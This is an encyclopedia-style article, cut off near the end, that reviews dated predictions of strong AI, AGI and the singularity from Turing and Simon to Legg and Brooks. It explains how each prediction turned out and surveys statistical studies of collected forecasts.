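# Predictions of strong AI since 1950: their record, and how sceptics and singularity panels have explained the delay

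## What strong AI and the singularity mean

Strong AI, as most predictions use the term, means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work a human can do. Since 1950, researchers and futurists have predicted when it will arrive. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", according to AGIRecord, an online collection of missed AI forecasts. No machine came close by 1985. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the current name for roughly the same goal, had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

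As of December 2026, experts disagree about whether strong AI has arrived. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia say it has arrived or is arriving. Many researchers question whether current AI systems have general intelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

Simon wrote about work and Huang about intelligence, and neither statement specifies what a machine would have to do for the prediction to come true. Anyone scoring such predictions has to decide that first.

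### Two senses of strong AI

The term has an older meaning, which comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguished weak AI from strong AI. In weak AI, the computer is a tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. Strong AI is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", that it literally understands, and that its program explains how people understand. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he thought strong AI was false.

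Searle aimed his argument at a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Such a program could read that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, and infer that he did not eat it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, unable to read Chinese, with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. People outside the room call one batch a story, another batch the questions, and his output the answers. His answers eventually read like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything the computer does, Searle concluded that running the program gives the computer no understanding either.

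One common reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand nothing. That answer works only if a man must be aware of any understanding within him, which a defender of the reply will deny.

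Forecasters mostly use "strong AI" in a different sense. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, quoted in *The Turing Trap* (2022), treated it as another name for human-level AI, a definition that doesn't depend on whether the machine has a mind. He contrasted it with "weak AI", which builds machines to help people, and added that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for.

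Suppose a program could do the whole job of a contract lawyer, including reading drafts, spotting troublesome clauses, arguing with the other side and learning a new client's habits, and could take up any other desk job equally well. It would be strong AI in the forecasters' sense. Searle's question of whether the program understands anything would still be open, because he granted in 1980 that the answers coming out of the Chinese room could be perfect.

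Searle's argument cannot explain why predictions failed, because it allows that a machine might reproduce all the behaviour and still lack a mind. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes this objection, which Ned Block also made, from the claim by J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose that no computational machine could reproduce human thinking. Their claim, if true, would be a reason for delay. Chalmers sets Searle's and Block's objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly through behaviour. He argues that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

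### The Turing test as a criterion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had already tried to replace the question about minds with one about behaviour. He thought it absurd to settle "Can machines think?" by asking how people use the words, which would mean taking an opinion poll. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the version usually used now, the interrogator faces one person and one machine and has to say which is the person.

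The participants type their answers, so voice and appearance don't affect the result, and the questions can cover almost any field. Turing conceded that the test might be unfair to machines. A man posing as a computer would give himself away at once by his arithmetic, and a machine might think in some way that is just as hard to disguise. Failing the test therefore proves little about whether a machine can think, although passing is some evidence that it can.

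Turing also expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often confuse this forecast of performance with the criterion, but it is a much lower bar than the game itself sets.

Results from 2025 showed how low Turing's bar is. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games in which undergraduates and paid online participants questioned a person and a program side by side. When the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Without that persona the figure was 36 per cent, which still cleared Turing's bar of 30 per cent. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled interrogators in 23 per cent of games, only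 seven points short of the bar.

The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange to see how the other party would react, but few tried it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects to high scores of this kind on the ground that a perfect imitation of a human should win only half the time. A program that beats real people at seeming human has probably exploited the judges' mistaken ideas of how people write. A pass like this one does not establish strong AI, because the interrogators did not probe the whole range of human thought.

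### AGI and HLMI

AGI has no single definition. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures it with the kinds of test psychologists give to people, on a scale where 100 per cent is AGI. The researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using humans as the standard, on the grounds that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

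These differences affect whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tested this against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family that counts task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, among them the psychological test battery and Chollet's measure, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, and the verdicts may be out of date because the systems have since improved a great deal. The method still shows how two people can agree on everything a system does and disagree about whether it is AGI.

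Surveys of researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under the fuller wording in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents should leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine can qualify even if employers are reluctant to buy it.

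Strong AI does not entail HLMI. A machine that could do all human intellectual work for a million dollars an hour would be strong AI, but it would be too expensive to meet the survey definition of HLMI. It might also be unable to do physical work such as fixing a pipe, and the definition covers "every task". Small changes of wording can move the forecasts by decades. The full automation of labour is nearly the same achievement as HLMI, though it is defined by occupations instead of tasks. Yet the researchers' combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, as Aguilera Briones notes.

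### From human level to the singularity

A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that one would quickly follow human-level machines. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, producing an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

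The argument starts from a machine that is already far more intelligent than humans. Chalmers added the steps before and after it. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then needs a separate premise for each step up.

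To go from AI to AI+, people must be able to extend the method that produced the first human-level machine. Machine learning can probably be extended, since better algorithms and more training tend to give better systems. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible, because making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the original brain.

The step from AI+ to AI++ requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most promising place to attack the argument. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no generation is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting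 point. Every machine still designs a better one, but the sequence never reaches superintelligence.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis needs growth to stay fast over several orders of magnitude, and that a record of rapid growth so far does not show that it will. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extended the curve to an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed. This puts the burden of proof on those who say machine intelligence won't level off too, although it does not show that they are wrong.

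An intelligence explosion is different from a speed explosion, though people often confuse the two. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and machines take over the design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the designers now run twice as fast, and the next two take six months and three months. If this continues, the times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. The designers become faster but no more intelligent. Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other.

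Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its best-known meaning. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he describes it as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and "our old models must be discarded", so that we can no longer foresee what comes next. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Other writers use the word loosely for any technological change too fast to predict, or strictly for growth that goes to infinity.

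Vinge's singularity does not require strong AI. He listed four routes to it: a superhuman computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A superintelligent machine would not be enough either, because it would also have to be free to drive events. The engineer Eric Drexler thought people could confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical, and his singularity depends on his being right about that. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen, and named Searle's Chinese room argument among the possible reasons. That seems a mistake, at least for runaway growth in what machines can do, because the argument does not rule out a program designing a better one.

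### What would count as fulfilment

A prediction of strong AI or the singularity may be based on any of five criteria, and a machine can meet some of them but not others.

| Criterion | Term that rests on it | What would count as fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing test | Interrogators who question a person and a machine side by side cannot pick out the machine more often than chance. Turing's own forecast needs only 70 per cent correct or less after five minutes. |
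| All intellectual tasks | Strong AI in the forecasters' sense; most definitions of AGI | One system does the full range of mental work as well as competent adults, including unfamiliar tasks it has to learn. Brilliant results in some fields do not make up for failure in others. |
| All paid work | HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, physical tasks included. Employers need not have adopted them. |
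| Self-improvement | Intelligence explosion | Machines design better successors without human researchers, and the gains do not shrink away over the generations. AI that speeds up human researchers falls short. |
| Consciousness or understanding | Strong AI in Searle's sense | No agreed test exists. If Searle is right, no behaviour could settle it, and one would need to know which physical processes produce a mind. |

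Simon's prediction belongs in the third row, and his phrase "any work" sets nearly the highest bar there. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar in the same row, since "most" economically valuable work allows many exceptions. Huang's announcement and one made the same week by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are harder to place, and harder to test than Simon's prediction. Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" and, when reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

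## Dated predictions by individuals, and how they turned out

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000, interrogators would correctly tell a machine from a human no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) at one point lists this as a prediction that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000, a stronger claim than Turing made. The organisers of a 2014 contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy had fooled a third of the judges, and GPT-4.5 easily passed Turing's threshold in 2025. His date was therefore between fourteen and twenty-five years too early, depending on which result is counted.

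Turing was right about the hardware. He predicted machines with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, roughly 125 megabytes, and ordinary desktop computers had that much by 2000.

Turing also made a forecast with a much longer timescale, which people rarely quote. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest in which the machine would have a real chance with no questions barred. Turing thought that was at least a hundred years away. Machines may turn out to pass the easy version of his test later than he predicted and the hard version sooner.

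### From Dartmouth to *Life* magazine, 1955 to 1970

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College. The workshop, held in the summer of 1956, gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. The four wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over the summer.

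Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, because in 2014 machines still could not do everything it listed. That seems too harsh, since the proposal predicted only a significant advance on at least one problem, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the workshop with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in formal logic. But the proposal is too vague to score, because it is unclear whether the program was a "significant" advance and whether the workshop can take credit for something its guests had mostly written beforehand.

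Armstrong and colleagues also consider what a careful reader should have believed about the Dartmouth proposal in 1955. The organisers had built computers and worked out much of the theory behind them. Their plan broke the problem into parts, and machines were already doing calculations that only skilled people had been able to do. Nobody yet had reason to suspect that parsing English would be harder than those calculations. One reason for doubt was that Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such machines had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, which makes its failure a warning about relying on credentials.

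In a talk in November 1957, Simon presented four predictions, all of which were supposed to come true within ten years. He and Newell published them in the journal *Operations Research* in 1958, so accounts differ on the date. Some, such as Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, credit Simon alone.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years late. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam told Popular Science that people fifty years earlier would have imagined such a machine as a general intelligence, able to write poetry and tell right from wrong. Deep Blue could do neither. The prediction came true without bringing strong AI any closer, which is a problem for any forecast that treats success at a single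 hard task as a sign of general ability.

They also predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. People had stated both conjectures long before, so a strict reader could say that the machines proved these theorems without discovering them. Read less strictly, the prediction came true 28 years late, or 58 if the Robbins conjecture was not important enough.

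Simon and Newell's third prediction was that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", but they did not say which critics, or how many, had to be convinced. From the 1980s, the composer David Cope's programs wrote pieces in the style of Bach and Chopin that impressed some listeners and irritated others.

The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs" or of qualitative statements about such programs. It was false in 1968 and still is. The second option makes the prediction easier to meet, and psychologists did borrow the language of processing and storage, but most theories of personality, development or mental illness have never been statements about programs.

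Simon predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and he was clearly wrong. I. J. Good was more careful, saying only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000. No such machine was built by then, so his forecast still counts as a miss, though one outcome can't prove a probability estimate wrong.

In his 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is thirty years at most, the deadline was 1997. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess that year, but no program could hold a sensible conversation or recognise the objects in an ordinary photograph.

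In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, according to histories of the field by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier. Popular Science repeats the forecast without the denial, as do many lists of failed predictions. Minsky's 1967 book gives his denial some support, because its estimate was a generation, and he would have had to cut that to a few years in a short time. Darrach wrote that other researchers found the timetable optimistic and often asked for fifteen years instead. That would have been 1985, the same year as Simon's deadline, so Darrach probably described the mood accurately even if Minsky never said the words attributed to him.

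### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Later forecasters chose more distant dates and based them on trends in computer hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038. He supported this date with an estimate of the brain's computing power.

Vernor Vinge opens his 1993 paper by predicting that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". That sets a deadline of 2023, though later in the paper he gives 2030 as his outer limit. No machine had superhuman general intelligence in 2023. But Vinge wrote of having the means to create one, and a defender could say that the chips and methods existed by then and only needed more money and time. The 2030 date is a better test of his prediction, and it has not yet passed.

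Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text and speech recognition systems, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that machines would pass the Turing test by 2029. He also made many smaller predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and gave each of nine volunteers the list in a random order to score. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, two years after the nominal date. In 531 assessments, the volunteers rated 27 per cent true, 15 per cent weakly true, 14 per cent weakly false and 32 per cent false, and could not classify the rest. A second group, which worked without blinding or a random order, was harsher and rated 57 per cent false or weakly false.

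Kurzweil's own count was very different. Reviews he commissioned gave him 102 right out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

Armstrong and colleagues think a 42 per cent success rate is impressive, because many of the predictions were specific enough to fail on a detail. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that people would harvest spare computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They trust his method of extending computing trends more than his judgement, since someone who scores himself at 94 per cent is not learning much from his mistakes. His success with gadgets is also weak evidence for his 2029 Turing test prediction, because most of the 2009 predictions concerned what people would do with faster and smaller computers, and passing the test also requires the right software.

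In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set the singularity for 2045. He wrote that the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. That comparison probably cannot be checked, because there is no unit for measuring humanity's total intelligence.

### The bet on the Turing test

The 2029 prediction is much easier to check, because Kurzweil bet money on it. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made the first wager on Long Bets, a website for public bets on the long-term future. Each staked 10,000 dollars, with Kapor betting that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity.

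Kapor argued that people are embodied creatures whose knowledge comes from their senses, their feelings and their lives among other people. Much of that knowledge is never written down, so skilled questioning would expose a machine that had learned only from text. He also doubted that the brain is enough like a computer for faster computers to match it. Kurzweil replied that hardware would reach the brain's capacity well before 2029, and that better brain scans would let engineers copy the way the brain works. He said a machine could then learn from human writing and gain experience through a virtual body.

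Language models have weakened both Kurzweil's argument and Kapor's. Engineers achieved fluent conversation by training large networks on text. Kurzweil had expected them to do it by copying the brain from scans, and Kapor had thought that training on text would not be enough.

Under the rules, three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three humans. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

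The experiment by Jones and Bergen, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, was a much easier test because judges had only five minutes to split between two conversations. Even so, Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same persona won only 56 per cent of its games, which was statistically no different from an even split, and GPT-4o without a persona won 21 per cent. A program that can get through five minutes with charming, vague answers may still contradict itself in the second hour, or fail when a judge teaches it an unfamiliar game and then changes the rules.

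The result makes Kapor's side of the bet look weaker than it did in 2002, when no program came close to winning even the short version. It does not settle the bet, which runs to the end of 2029.

### Shane Legg's forecast for 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has predicted nearly the same date for human-level AI for more than twenty years. At the end of 2009, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for the previous ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traces the forecast to 2001, when Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and accepted its claim that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades.

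In the 2009 post Legg gave the date as a probability distribution, with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. He was 90 per cent sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, since he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. (The fastest machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and the first to pass the mark did so in 2022.) The remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. Neuroscientists already had a fair idea of how the brain learns from reward, and Legg guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have something that could do the work of the cortex.

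In a comment under the post, Carl Shulman objected that other people with the same knowledge did not agree with these dates. He argued that Legg would need to explain why they were wrong to be 90 per cent sure of an eighteen-year window. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave similar estimates, but admitted that this sample might be biased.

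Two years later, in 2011, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. The middle of his forecast had hardly changed, but the late end was now more than a decade later, so he seems to have become less sure how late human-level AI might arrive. At the end of that year he added a shorter-term prediction, that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, having learnt basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The closest match was DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and control a robot arm, but could not hear. It appeared in 2022, more than two years after his deadline.

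Legg repeated the 50 per cent figure for 2028 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. This was a small increase in confidence, because on his 2011 figures the chance of AGI by 2028 should have dropped to 40 in 90, or 44 per cent, once 2018 had passed without it.

Legg has also become more precise about what he is predicting. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the date now applies to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which could also achieve things like new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. He would accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed tests of all the typical tasks and teams with full access to its workings then searched for months without finding a weak point. Few forecasters have proposed such a demanding test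 for their own prediction. But his original phrase, "roughly human level", could have meant either kind of AGI, so anyone who took it to mean full AGI will think he has given himself extra time.

The 2009 post included a joke that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. In September 2026, after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI announced that AGI had arrived, Legg was among those who disagreed. He called the announcements premature and said he was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November, amid a run of AI results in mathematics and physics, he raised the figure to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reported.

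Most earlier forecasters gave dates that passed, and the next forecaster again gave a date some decades away. Legg has kept to his date, which was nineteen years away in 2009 and is now about two years away. His consistency shows that predicted dates for AGI need not recede as time passes, but it doesn't make his forecast right, and one outcome can't refute a forecast that gives a probability of 65 per cent.

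### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was badly wrong, even though forecasts about one profession should be easier than forecasts about all intellectual work.

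AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as missed. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of reading images, and believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then the radiology staff of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by more than half since 2016. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis, so a program can match them at reading scans without replacing them. Hinton's explanation is reasonable, but it changes the prediction, because advice to stop training radiologists only makes sense if the whole job is about to disappear.

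The same website has graded four other forecasts. It marks one as a success, the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marks the other three as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so their success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

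### Predictions by sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He thought that early success in the field repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as remarkably good foresight from an outsider, and they agree with him that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context.

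Dreyfus's record on chess is less clear. He made fun of Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would be champion by 1968, and pointed out how badly the programs of the day played. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off. Yet in 1967 Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, beat Dreyfus himself and entered tournaments against amateurs. Dreyfus later insisted that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. He was right that no computer would be champion by 1968, but if "decent" means good enough to beat an ordinary player, a decent program was only two years away.

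Dreyfus's larger claim has failed. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers, in which case nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. In the long run, people would have to think of "non-digital automata". The systems that now translate, converse and prove theorems all run on digital computers. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that he was overconfident, like the people he criticised.

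Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept the most thorough record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen "by" a given year, that others would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and that the least likely would not happen in his lifetime, meaning before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

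In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, Brooks settled seven predictions ahead of their dates. He had predicted, for instance, that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as help with getting out of bed and washing. He already counts this as correct because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of them. Nineteen predictions remain, and five of those are not due in his lifetime.

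Three of Brooks's remaining predictions are about minds. He expects no AI system with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also expects no robot before 2050 to have any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence as a six-year-old understands it. The last prediction is the closest he comes to saying that strong AI will not arrive by a given date, although a machine could do all human intellectual work without the kind of self-awareness he describes.

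Brooks is open about his mistakes, but he scores his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling this. They did become the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper already existed, as he had said it would, but they are deep-learning systems and so do not fit his wording. He was stricter about his prediction that companies would deploy a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025. In January 2026 he called it too optimistic because chatbots remember only the text in front of them. OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations in 2024, though this fell far short of the continuous understanding Brooks had in mind.

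Brooks's kind of prediction can also be right in more ways than a forecast that something will happen by a given year. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. His good score is mainly evidence that robotics and transport companies promised too much in 2017, and is weaker evidence about how long strong AI will take.

### The results together

In the table, "false" means the deadline has passed and the event has not clearly happened, and "late" means it happened after the deadline. For readers who accept the announcements of September 2026, Minsky's 1967 prediction and the *Life* remark change from false to late, but Simon's 1965 prediction remains false because it also covers physical work.

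| Result | Prediction | What had to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Simon and Newell, 1958 (psychology) | Most theories take the form of programs or statements about them | 1968 |
| False | Simon, 1965 | Machines do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| False | Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| False | Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI substantially solved | About 1997 |
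| False | Attributed to Minsky, 1970; he denied it | A machine with average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |
| False | Dreyfus, 1965 (limits) | Digital computers soon reach their boundary | None given |
| False | Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning makes training radiologists pointless | 2021, or 2026 at the latest |
| Late | Turing, 1950 | Interrogators right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes | About 2000; met in 2014 or 2025 |
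| Late | Simon and Newell, 1958 (chess) | A computer is world champion | 1968; met in 1997 |
| Late | Simon and Newell, 1958 (theorem) | A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1968; met in 1996 or 2026 |
| Open | Legg, 2009 to 2026 | Minimal AGI, now at 65 per cent | 2028 |
| Open | Kurzweil, 1999, and the bet with Kapor | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Open | Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 |
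| Open | Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 |
| Open | Brooks, 2018 | No robot understands its own existence or people's as a six-year-old does | 2050 |
| Too vague | Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | A "significant advance" on at least one problem | Summer 1956 |
| Too vague | Simon and Newell, 1958 (music) | Critics accept a computer's music as valuable | 1968 |
| Too vague | Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, with a billionfold gain in intelligence | 2045 |

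Every prediction listed here that set a deadline before 2020 for human-level AI failed, and those still open fall due between 2028 and 2050. But these are famous cases, and people remember forecasts that were bold or badly wrong, so the failure rate here is not a reliable estimate for forecasters as a whole.

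## Statistical studies of collected predictions

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for every AI prediction they could find. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their best-known result, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet column. Some of their other results have held up better.

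### The 2012 dataset

Wang and Potter collected 257 predictions made since 1950. They counted almost any claim about the future of AI, including philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Few of those could be compared, because some forecasters gave a range of years and others described childlike or superintelligent machines.

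Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, which he called the median estimate. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. Some people had dated only a limited AI or a superintelligence, and he used those dates unchanged because the collection had about equal numbers of each. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

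These choices can move a prediction by decades. AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, pointed out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that the midpoint rule may put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. Armstrong knew that his readings were open to dispute. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he released versions of the spreadsheet with and without his estimates and asked readers to produce their own. The spreadsheet includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

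AI Impacts produced its own estimates by recording the earliest year by which a forecaster's words implied that AI was more likely than not. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions that the same person had made within ten years. With a few additions, this left 65 predictions. The median year was 2030 by Armstrong's method, both before and after the cleaning, and 2037 by AI Impacts' method. The median is therefore fairly stable, even though individual entries are not.

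The collection is also more likely to include early dates than late ones, and no way of reading the entries can fix this. The original version counted Ray Kurzweil's side of the bet on the Turing test as a prediction but left out Mitch Kapor's. When people had been asked whether AI would come within seventy years, later or never, it recorded those who said "within seventy years" as predicting AI in seventy years and left out the rest.

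Even a careful collector would miss some predictions of late dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest have no reason to, so a collector who reads all ten books will find only the earlier half of the predictions. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that such biases move the median predicted date by less than a decade.

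### Experts and non-experts

The predicted dates vary widely. Gaps of fifty years between them are common, and seven are later than 2100. Armstrong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 26 years when those seven are excluded.

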